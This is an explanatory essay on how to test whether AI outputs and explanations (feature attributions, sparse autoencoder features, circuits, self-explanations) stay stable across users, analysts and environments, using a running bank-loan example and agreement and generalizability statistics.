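# Testing whether AI explanations and outputs stay stable across users, studies and environments

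## What is being tested, and under which changes it should hold

Stability testing checks whether an AI system's results stay the same when something changes that should not affect them. The results can be outputs, such as answers, scores, decisions or actions, or explanations of why the system produced an output. An explanation can come from a mathematical method, a human analyst or the system itself. People often rely on results that someone else obtained, possibly with different settings or among different people.

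Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications and lends to anyone who scores at least 0.50. One applicant scores 0.35 and the bank turns her down. The score and the refusal are outputs. The bank's software also produces an explanation, which is that her existing debts lowered the score most and her income lowered it somewhat. She gets this explanation in a two-line letter and has to decide whether to pay off a credit card before she applies again. A reviewer at the bank gets the same explanation with figures and has to decide whether to overrule the model. A year later, an outside auditor checking whether the bank turns people down on unlawful grounds reruns the explanation software on the stored file with settings she chose. Meanwhile, a second branch, where most customers are self-employed, has started using the model, and its managers assume that debt matters most there too.

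The output or the explanation can change without the other at any of these points. The auditor may get exactly 0.35 again but find the applicant's short time in her job listed as the top reason instead of her debts. Or a small correction to the file may turn the refusal into an approval while the ranking of reasons stays the same. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, goes further and separates the explanation procedure from the information it yields. An odd-looking reason may therefore come from a flawed model or a flawed procedure, and a reader cannot tell which from the reason alone.

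### Four kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input feature (income, debt, years in the job) a number for its contribution to one output. The best-known family of methods is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a shared cost among the players who incurred it. The idea is to start from a comparison group of applicants, swap in one applicant's details one at a time in random order, and record how much each swap changes the score. Suppose the group averages 0.60 and only two features matter. If income goes in first, the score falls to 0.50, and debt then lowers it to 0.35. If debt goes in first, the score falls to 0.40, and income then lowers it to 0.35. Averaged over the two orders, debt contributes −0.175 and income −0.075, which add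 up to the full difference of −0.25.

Ten features have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so software often samples feature combinations, one of several shortcuts that *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes. Two runs on the same file can then give slightly different numbers. The numbers also depend on the comparison group. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) showed that there are many ways to treat a feature as absent, and that the resulting values can differ a great deal even though all are called Shapley values. In one version, a feature that the model never uses can receive a large share of the credit because it is correlated with one that the model does use.

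The next two kinds of explanation concern what happens inside a neural network. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite the first network's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is called an SAE feature, as distinct from an input feature such as income. An analyst or another language model labels each entry based on the texts that activate it most strongly, perhaps as "missed payments". Both the dictionary and the labels can therefore change when the training or labeling is repeated.

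A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the analyst, carries out some behaviour. In a bank's language model, it might be the route by which a mention of a missed payment leads to a refusal. Analysts look for circuits by replacing the activity of some parts and checking whether the behaviour suffers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, distinguishes circuits that trace a single input from circuits for a general capability. Analysts define a general capability by a set of example inputs, so what they find depends on which examples they choose.

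Self-explanations are a language model's own statements of why it answered as it did. Anyone can get one by asking a follow-up question. The model generates them by the same process as its other text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that this process gives the model no view of how it reached its decision, so a self-explanation can be highly convincing and still wrong about the cause. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that self-explanations still help an observer predict what the model will do in other cases. Like any other output, a self-explanation can change with the wording of the question.

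### What stability is, and what it is not

Stability is the degree to which a result stays the same when something changes that should not affect it. Barez and colleagues define it in nearly these words, and their examples of such changes are random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices), small changes of settings, and paraphrases of the input. Anything that a stability test varies is called a condition. No formula determines which conditions should not affect the result, so someone has to judge, for example, that the auditor's choice of seed should be irrelevant and that the applicant's debts should matter.

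Terms vary across the literature. Dembinsky and colleagues use "consistency" to mean getting the same explanation when the same case is repeated, an idea they trace to 1995, and "continuity" to mean getting similar explanations for similar cases. Stability in the broad sense covers both.

Stability does not cover accuracy, which is whether the output is right, such as whether the applicant would in fact have repaid. A model that rejects every applicant is perfectly stable, but it is wrong about those who would have repaid. Explanations can't be judged from accuracy either. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) constructs a reliable model and a compromised one that match on accuracy and every other check of their predictions, but differ in their explanations and in how well they perform once deployed.

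Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually drives the output. Software that gave "existing debts" as the reason for every refusal would be perfectly stable but wrong for many applicants. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) states formally that an explanation that never changes trivially passes many stability conditions but carries no information. Stability and faithfulness also require different evidence. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), the stability score comes from comparing ten explanations of the same prediction with one another, while the faithfulness score comes from altering features that the explanation marks as relevant or irrelevant and checking whether the model's prediction changes.

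Robustness to deliberate attack differs from stability, although some authors group them together. A stability test uses changes that occur in ordinary use, whereas an attacker searches for the one change that does damage, and may find it even where a hundred ordinary paraphrases did no harm. Someone with access to a model can even adjust it so that its predictions barely change while its explanations hide a bias. Instability can also make an attack unnecessary, because a dishonest bank with an unstable explanation method can rerun the software until it produces a convenient reason.

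### Users, studies, environments, and the baseline under all of them

The conditions worth varying fall into three groups. The first concerns users. The applicant and the loan officer may ask a language model the same question in different words, or mention who they are, and the decision should not depend on either. They may also interpret the same list of contributions differently, with one concluding that debt caused the refusal and the other that income did.

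Other conditions are choices made in the study itself. The auditor may choose a different random seed, comparison group, explanation method or set of example cases, and a second auditor with equal training may choose differently. If the choices are all defensible and the conclusion depends on which ones the auditor made, part of the conclusion comes from the auditor.

Environments differ in the cases they supply and in how the system runs. The second branch has different customers, and it may also use a different version of the software or record income differently. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was checked on and the data it now receives. Changes of environment are the hardest family to interpret, because they usually alter several things at once, some of which should affect the result.

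All three kinds of change need to be compared with a repeat baseline, which is the variation that appears when someone reruns the same test without deliberately changing anything. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model can return different outputs, and different self-explanations, for exactly the same input. Sampled Shapley values also vary between runs, and people may interpret the same explanation differently on different days. Suppose the bank wants to know whether a language model treats customers and loan officers differently. It runs 100 files through the model twice, once with the request worded as a customer would put it and once as a loan officer would, and 12 decisions differ. If 11 decisions also differ when the loan officer's request is run twice unchanged, little of the difference can be attributed to the type of user. A random seed's effect is part of the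 baseline when the software picks a new seed on every run, but the seed is a condition when the analyst sets it in order to compare seeds.

### Which variation is acceptable

Differences in wording and level of detail don't count against a result if the reason stays the same. For example, a letter to the applicant might read "you already owe a lot for someone on your income", while the reviewer's screen shows a debt contribution of −0.175. Herrewijnen and colleagues count this kind of adaptation among the main attractions of self-explanations. A letter that cited her short time in the job would count against the result, because it would give a different reason for the same decision. The difference can be hard to judge in practice, because simplifying means leaving things out. Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that a language model asked to put a technical explanation into plain words may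 omit a cause or invent one. A workable check is to compare only what the two versions assert (which factors, in which direction, in what order of importance). A letter that names only the largest factor passes this check, but one that puts the second-largest factor first fails.

Explanations may also differ because they answer different questions. "Why was my score below average?" and "What would have got me the loan?" can have different correct answers for the same file. For this reason, *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) asks for agreement only among methods that share a goal. It also requires the methods to give distinct explanations for distinct models or cases. Even methods with a common goal may build in different assumptions. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) notes that SHAP and LIME, another popular attribution method, can be expected to disagree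 even when both are faithful. Explanations may also differ when two reasons are each sufficient. If the applicant would have been rejected for her debts alone, and also for her missed payments alone, two explanations that each name only one of these reasons are incomplete but do not contradict each other.

Sometimes a model's output changes abruptly between similar inputs. Two applicants with almost the same income may fall on either side of a cut-off that the model has learned, and get different scores for different reasons. An explanation that changes sharply between them then reflects the model's actual behavior, and smoothing it would make it less faithful. Bove and colleagues therefore treat this instability as a possible virtue, though a user who sees the two applicants as alike will probably not see it as one.

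The second branch raises the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the model gives self-employed customers lower scores. At the first branch, where customers are mixed, employment type separates high scores from low ones and ranks near the top of the list of reasons. At the second branch, almost everyone is self-employed, so employment type explains almost none of the difference between one customer's score and another's. Both rankings are correct. To check whether anything else has changed, the bank can send one file through both branches. If they use the same model, the score should match, and so should the attributions, up to the repeat baseline, provided that both branches use the same comparison group. If the second branch has retrained the model on its own customers, the bank can no longer expect either to match. Two models can reach the same decision in different ways, and Dembinsky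 and colleagues reject the requirement, common in earlier frameworks, that the models' explanations should agree.

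## Why an unstable explanation is weak evidence

In the auditor's rerun, the score stays at 0.35 but time in the job replaces debts as the top reason. The auditor changed only a setting she was free to choose, so the top reason depends partly on that setting. The applicant received one letter, based on one run, and cannot tell from it how much of the stated reason comes from the model.

### From an explanation to a claim about the model

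An explanation is evidence about a model to the extent that a different model would have produced a different explanation. Suppose the auditor initially thinks it equally likely that the model relies mainly on debt or mainly on time in the job. Across the settings a competent analyst might choose, the software ranks debt first in 60% of runs if the model relies mainly on debt, and in 40% if it relies mainly on time in the job. A single run that ranks debt first is then 1.5 times as likely if the model relies mainly on debt, so it raises her probability of debt from 50% to 60%. If the software ranked the right factor first in 95% of runs, the same result would raise her probability to 95%.

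More runs help if the disagreement comes from random sampling. If each run picks the right factor 60% of the time, that factor will be ahead after a hundred independent runs about 97% of the time. But if the disagreement comes from a choice such as the comparison group, more runs with the same group don't remove the effect of that choice.

The harm an unstable explanation causes depends on how the reader acts on it. The applicant may spend her savings on paying off the card and get the same refusal. An engineer who sees postcode at the top of the list may remove it and retrain the model. The repair will seem to have worked because postcode is gone from the explanation, even if retraining with another seed would have made it disappear anyway. The auditor can't clear the bank of using an unlawful reason just because that reason didn't appear in one run. Bove and colleagues note that customers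 can also take shifting reasons as proof that the model is unfair and reject the whole system.

A regulator who receives one filed statement doesn't see the statements that other analytic choices would have produced. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven such choices and traces their effects through to the regulatory text. In research, the same problem affects claims that a particular circuit performs a task, because later work that builds on the circuit depends on the first team's choice of example inputs.

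### When several explanations fit equally well

Better software can't always fix this, because more than one explanation may fit the evidence. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions together determine it uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to explanations of neural networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. An explanation is non-identifiable if incompatible alternatives meet the same standards equally well. They count two explanations as incompatible if both have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

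*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues for stricter statistical standards in this research, gives a minimal example. A tiny model takes an input of 0 or 1, copies it to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. In the bank's case, the input could be a missed payment and the output a refusal. An analyst tests a candidate circuit by setting everything outside it to 0 and checking whether the output is still correct. A alone, B alone, and the two together all pass. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the pair but leaves A and B tied.

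That preference has eliminated the right answer, which is the circuit containing both A and B. If the analyst forces A to 1 for a customer with no missed payment, the model's output is a refusal, but the circuit containing only B predicts an approval. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves only the pair. The analyst could find these experiments because the model has two units and she knew how they were connected. Finding such experiments in a large network is an open problem.

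Méloux and colleagues tested how common such ties are in networks small enough to check every candidate. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Explaining the network means saying which simpler logic gates, such as AND and OR, it combines and which neurons carry them out. The team tried both of the approaches researchers usually take.

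One way is to look for the circuit before interpreting it. The team ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed every way of reading its neurons as logic gates that fit the neurons' activity, which gave about 536 readings per circuit on average and 45,543 in total. The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that could hold its intermediate steps. To test a match, the team transplanted those neurons' activity from one input to another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms on this network. Both passed perfectly, with a combined 159 different ways of assigning their intermediate steps to neurons.

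The team then repeated the search with other random seeds, logic gates and network sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. These counts exclude networks where the search found nothing, and the circuit counts are lower bounds because the team skipped the densest circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. The team also found multiple explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a gate.

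These are toy networks, and large language models might behave differently. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tie in GPT-2, an early language model. The task was to complete sentences like "Ana and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a pen to", where the right answer is Ana. The researchers found one subnetwork that could do this, then searched for another while penalizing reuse of the first one's connections. Both subnetworks got every example right. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, which is 4.1% of the connections in either. Because of the penalty, this figure indicates how little two successful subnetworks can overlap, and ordinary reruns may overlap more.

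The problem also varies from case to case. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three small language models two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Overwriting 12 selected neurons often made a model prefer the intermediate answer, France, to Paris. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where overwriting the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was initially less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the link with confidence is tentative.

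### Replies to the argument

One good defence of differing explanations is that they can all be true if they describe different levels. For example, a refusal can be explained in terms of debts and also in terms of neurons. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction, so the same circuit can have different interpretations at different levels. This defence doesn't cover the small-network results, because Méloux and colleagues held the goal and the level fixed.

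They also discuss a more pragmatic version. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. Perhaps explanations of a network likewise need only predict its behaviour and help people control it. But explanations that agree on every ordinary input can disagree once somebody intervenes, so they are interchangeable only for the questions on which they agree. An engineer who believed that A alone caused the refusals would switch A off, and the refusals would continue because of B.

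Instability can also reveal how a model works. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for different variants of one task can share few connections and work poorly on each other's variants, which suggests that the model handles the variants differently. A stable result would have hidden this difference. When the researchers mixed two tasks that the model handles by distinct mechanisms, existing methods returned a single circuit that merged the two mechanisms and was about as faithful as the separate circuits.

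This reply works when the inputs have changed, because the model may respond differently to different inputs. It is much weaker when the analyst has changed only the seed of the explanation software, because the model did the same thing both times. Even then, the spread of results may show that the model has redundant pathways, but a reader who sees only one run can't learn this.

When a detailed claim is unstable, a coarser one may still hold. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different structures that were functionally interchangeable in Pythia, a family of open research models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. A claim about what such circuits compute can be stable even if a claim about which components they contain is not. Analysts still have to check whether their circuits are interchangeable, because *Explanation Multiplicity* made a similar measurement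 on its own circuits and found that they were not.

A ranking of features sometimes has to be less specific to be both stable and faithful to the models it explains. Suppose income and credit limit rise and fall together so closely that the bank could train two equally good models, one relying more on income and the other more on credit limit. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no single ranking can then put every pair of features in order and be faithful to both models. Such a ranking must place either income or credit limit higher, which contradicts one of the models. Allowing ties removes the contradiction, but the applicant could then learn only that both features mattered, not which mattered more.

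### Why stability is not enough

An analyst can always gain stability by claiming less. In the extreme case, the software prints "debt, income, time in job" for every applicant and every model. The list is perfectly stable, but debt comes first in 100% of runs whether the model relies on debt or on time in the job. The auditor's probability therefore stays at 50%, whereas the unstable software raised it to 60%.

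To catch a constant explanation, the auditor has to change something that should affect it. A drastic option is to replace the model's learned weights with random ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) did this layer by layer to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's answer. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers had randomized. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird", so inspecting the maps by eye had not exposed the problem.

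The result of such a test depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the test. A method that fails is therefore uninformative on that task but may still be useful on another.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar control for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. A language model described each SAE feature, then used the description to judge which marked words really activated the feature. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and randomised models. They fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced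 the representation of each input word with fresh random noise. Features from the randomised models often responded to a single word, such as "small" or "tasks", which is easy to describe but reflects the text more than anything the model has learned. A measure of how many different words activate each feature did separate the two kinds of model. Heap and colleagues therefore attribute the similarity to the scores and do not conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

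In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and held parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When the researchers used the features to edit the model's behaviour, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72 respectively. On artificial data with 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, three of the four autoencoder designs tested recovered only 7–9% of the features while accounting for 71% of the variation in the data.

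*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses of the time reported activity related to the people's emotions because they did not correct for the many comparisons. The paper proposes a test for the equivalent mistake in AI research. The analyst runs the same method on, say, 100 randomised copies of the network and counts how many score at least as well as the trained network. If the count is *k*, the p-value is (*k* + 1)/101.

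The paper applies this test to probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a network's internal activity. At every layer of the language model BERT, probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those of probes on the randomised copies. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the copies only in the middle layers. The representations of the input words already contain much of this information, and it survives a pass through random layers. In a Pythia model, however, probes for the locations of named places clearly beat those on the randomised versions in the final layers.

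Methods that intervene on a network can also produce unreliable explanations if they give the analyst enough freedom. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) varied how flexibly an analyst may match a network's activity to the steps of an algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites it as proving that existing methods of this kind can, in general, produce explanations for random networks.

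Even a stable finding that passes a comparison with random components may not support the obvious interpretation. In a separate experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a small model that was answering two-option questions about capital cities. Switching them off reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while switching off 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased questions and, at 24%, for new ones. These results don't show that the neurons help the model recall capitals. When Yavuz replaced their activity on one question with their activity on another, the model's answer barely changed. The neurons were doing nearly the same thing on every question, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about Paris in particular.

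## Designing the test and choosing the measures

A stability test has to start from the claim that someone wants to rely on. The bank's auditor would write down that claim, the conditions under which it should hold, and the largest change she will tolerate. She would then measure the repeat baseline, vary the conditions, compare the differences with what chance would produce, and report how uncertain the result is. Setting the tolerance before she sees the results prevents her from choosing one to fit them.

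### Writing the plan

The auditor needs a more specific claim to test than "the explanation is stable." She can test "debt is the largest factor in this refusal" by rerunning one file many times, but she needs many files to test "debt is usually among the three largest factors at this bank." She also has to decide whether her claim covers only these 100 files or all files like them, and only these three analysts or any competent analyst. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction between a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two estimates may be almost equal, but the second is less certain because the questions are only a sample, so two models can differ significantly on the first and not on the second.

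The conditions on the auditor's list should leave the question unchanged. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested language models that grade other systems' work. They added typos and line breaks and swapped in synonyms, but they regard a prompt with a reordered rubric as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires every variant of a prompt to keep the same task, answer format and scoring method. By this standard, the auditor may use a different random sample of past customers as the comparison group, but she may not replace "Why was my score below average?" with "What would have got me the loan?"

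The tolerance depends on what people do with the result. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, suggest identifying the smallest result that would change practice. A shift of 0.02 in the score affects only applicants within 0.02 of the bank's cut-off, while a change in the top reason affects everyone who acts on the letter, so the score and the reason need separate tolerances. Choi and colleagues took their tolerance from convention, accepting a grader if a measure of its consistency varied by less than 10% across prompt variants. That threshold is transparent, but it has no particular link to how much variation users of the grades can accept. The decision about how strict to be with each kind of claim comes at the end of the process.

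The auditor runs every condition several times unchanged to get the repeat baseline. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that with a single answer per prompt, researchers can't separate the prompt's effect from sampling noise and may mistake the noise for an effect of the prompt.

### One condition at a time, or all together

The simplest design changes one condition at a time and holds the rest at their usual values. Suppose a second applicant scores 0.60, averaged over enough reruns to make noise negligible. He scores 0.59 with the loan officer's wording and 0.58 with the other branch's software. If the two effects simply add up, he would score 0.57 with both changes, above the cut-off of 0.50.

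A crossed design also tests the changed wording and software together. Suppose the score there is 0.45, which is a refusal. The extra drop of 0.12 is an interaction, meaning that the effect of the wording depends on the software. The auditor won't find it by repeating the other three cells, however often she does so. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends varying one condition at a time as a starting point when there are many conditions and little time, but warns that this cannot detect interactions.

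The number of combinations grows quickly when conditions are crossed. Five conditions with three levels each make 3⁵ = 243 combinations, before any repeats. A fractional design runs only a balanced subset. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested five optional ingredients in the training of small language models. It used 16 of the 32 possible on/off combinations, each with two random seeds. That was enough to estimate the effect of each ingredient and of each of the ten pairs. However, the design cannot separate the joint effect of two ingredients from the joint effect of the other three. Estimating the average and the 15 effects also uses up all 16 combinations, so the second seed is needed to show how much of an effect could be noise.

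### Measuring the distance between two explanations

Suppose two runs on one file give these attributions, ignoring plus and minus signs:

| | Debt | Income | Time in job | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Run 2 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Euclidean distance squares the change in each feature, adds the squares and takes the square root. Here it is √(0.02² + 0.02²) = 0.028, which is small beside a debt contribution of 0.30. Top-*k* Jaccard distance is one minus the fraction of listed features that appear in both top-*k* lists. The top three features are debt, income and time in the job in the first run, and debt, missed payments and time in the job in the second. Two of the four listed features appear in both runs, so the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. A reviewer who sees the contributions would call the two runs nearly identical, but an applicant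 whose letter lists three reasons would read about her income in one case and her missed payments in the other.

The Jaccard distance ignores order within the list, so it would be 0 if debt and income swapped places at the top. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) accounts for order by comparing the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, then averaging the overlaps with weights that favour the top of the list. In the two runs above, the overlaps are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use a version in which the weights for four features are 0.25, 0.19, 0.14 and 0.42. The last weight is large because it includes all the remaining weight, and the last overlap is always 1 because both full lists contain every feature. The RBO is then 0.86, so the distance is 0.14. Swapping the top two features of the first run would instead give a distance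 of 0.25.

The measure should depend on the claim being tested. An engineer who feeds the attributions into another calculation needs the Euclidean distance. If a letter explaining a decision names three reasons in no particular order, the top-3 Jaccard distance fits. If it names only one, the auditor can count how often two runs put different features first. For conclusions that depend on a chain of analytic choices, the right measure is the flip rate, which is the probability that two different specifications lead to different conclusions.

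### What chance would produce

A Jaccard distance of 0.5 between two top-3 feature lists is hard to interpret without knowing the distance expected by chance. With four features, any two lists share at least two, so 0.5 is the largest possible distance, and random lists average 0.375. With ten features, random lists average 0.80, so a distance of 0.5 shows much more agreement than chance.

Even a poor explanation method would usually beat random lists, so Hwang and colleagues use a Mallows model, which generates two scrambled copies of one ranking. Each pair of features that is out of order multiplies a copy's probability by a factor *q*, which they set between 0.3 and 0.5. With four features, this gives an average top-3 distance between 0.23 and 0.31. For Euclidean distance, they randomly divide a fixed total among the features twice, with most of it going to a leading group. With four features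 and their central settings, the reference distance is about 0.12. The two runs in the table are therefore much closer together than the reference on Euclidean distance (0.028 against 0.12), but further apart on the top-3 list (0.5 against at most 0.31).

A single pair of runs can only score 0 or 0.5 here, so the auditor would compare the average over many pairs with the reference. She should also know that Hwang and colleagues chose *q* to match the scale of variation they saw in practice, and that they describe their baselines as yardsticks, not significance tests. A method that stays below such a baseline may be no worse than usual but still too unstable for the letter.

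### Agreement on decisions and scores

The obvious measure for yes-or-no decisions is the share of files on which two runs agree. In the earlier example, 12 of 100 decisions differed between the customer's wording and the loan officer's, so agreement was 88%. But if the model approves most applicants, even two unrelated sets of decisions would often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It equals (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ), where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance.

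Suppose that, out of 100 applicants, the model approves 80 under both wordings, refuses 8 under both, and approves 6 under only the first wording and 6 under only the second. Each wording then approves 86% of applicants. Two unrelated sets of decisions with that approval rate would agree on 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of applicants, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.50. If each wording instead approved half of the applicants, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76, even if the same number of applicants, 12, got different answers.

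In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) describes Gwet's AC1 as a steadier alternative when one answer dominates. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and comes to 0.84 for the bank with the 86% approval rate. Since 0.50 and 0.84 describe the same decisions, the auditor should publish the raw agreement and the approval rate alongside whichever coefficient she picks.

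Kappa handles two sets of categories. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of analysts, allows for missing answers, and lets the auditor choose how heavily to weight small differences. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose two analysts rate the importance of debt from 1 to 5 in four files, giving 1 and 2, 2 and 2, 4 and 5, and 5 and 5. If all mismatches count equally, the observed disagreement is 50%, because the analysts differ on two of the four files. The expected disagreement is 79%, the share of all possible pairs among the eight ratings that differ, so alpha is 0.36. If disagreement is measured by the squared difference, the observed average is 0.5, the expected average is 5.6, and alpha is 0.91. The auditor has to choose between these measures before seeing the ratings, based on whether a one-point difference would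 change anyone's decision.

For scores on a continuous scale, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between the items measured. The most important choice between its versions is whether a constant shift counts as disagreement. Suppose three applicants score 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60 at the first branch and 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70 at the second. The consistency version of the ICC is 1, because the differences between applicants are the same at both branches. The absolute-agreement version is 0.82. The bank needs the absolute version here because the middle applicant gets the loan at the second branch but not at the first. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise computing both, since a consistency value higher than the absolute one indicates a systematic shift.

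### Finding out where the variation comes from

An auditor can't decide from a single coefficient whether to hire another analyst, add a branch or just run the software more often. Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, informs that decision by dividing the variance among its sources. Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, describe the theory's two stages. A G study collects data, ideally crossed, and estimates the variance from each source. A D study then uses those estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be before anyone runs them.

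Suppose several analysts measure how much debt contributes to each applicant's score, in several environments and with repeated runs. The variance from real differences between applicants, called "case" variance, is 0.40. Analyst-by-case variance is 0.15, which reflects disagreement among analysts about whose score depends most on debt. Environment-by-case variance is 0.20, and run noise is 0.25. The example assumes no three-way interaction, to keep the arithmetic short.

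The generalizability coefficient is the expected reliability of an average over *a* analysts, *e* environments and *r* runs in each combination:

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15/*a* + 0.20/*e* + 0.25/(*a* × *e* × *r*))

With one analyst, one environment and one run, the coefficient is 0.40/1.00 = 0.40. Doing a hundred runs with the same analyst and environment nearly eliminates the run noise, but raises the coefficient only to 0.40/0.7525 = 0.53, and no number of further runs would take it past 0.54. Using three analysts and two environments, with five runs in each of the six combinations, takes only 30 runs per applicant and gives 0.40/0.558 = 0.72. Spreading 30 runs over five analysts and three environments gives 0.79.

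This coefficient is relative. It is about whether applicants keep their order, so it leaves out an analyst who reports higher contributions for everyone. The absolute coefficient, which Tavakol and Brennan call Phi, also counts such shifts as error, and it is the right one when somebody compares the figure with a fixed cut-off. Suppose analysts' overall levels have a variance of 0.06 and environments' overall levels 0.10, with no further interaction between the two. The denominator then gains 0.06/*a* + 0.10/*e*, and every design looks worse:

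| Analysts | Environments | Runs per combination | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The auditor needs at least two runs per combination to separate run noise from the highest-order interaction. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) analyses 14,400 automated essay scores from a fully crossed design, but it has only one score per combination, so it cannot separate the four-way interaction from error. Estimates are also less precise when a factor has few levels. For example, three analysts give only a very rough idea of how much analysts in general differ.

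The choice of "case", meaning the thing being measured, is also not obvious. Earlier work on language models used the test item, but *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) argues that a benchmark meant to compare AI systems should use the system. Differences between items then no longer count as signal, so the coefficient measures something different.

Messing applied the method to AILuminate, a benchmark on which language models judge whether other models' answers are safe. Differences among the three judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements over particular answers made up another 16.7%. Repeated runs contributed less than 0.5%. Compared with one prompt and one judge, three prompts and three judges would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using all three judges, five prompts and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times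 the original cost. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key and no judges, the questions themselves contributed the largest share of the variance, and adding questions was the best use of the budget. An auditor therefore needs to run her own small pilot before deciding whether to add judges, prompts, repeats or questions.

The method can also separate error by source. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate mathematics lessons from transcripts and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils later learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the variance in the error. The models agreed with one another more than with expert raters, so averaging over more models would have made the ratings more stable but left most of the error.

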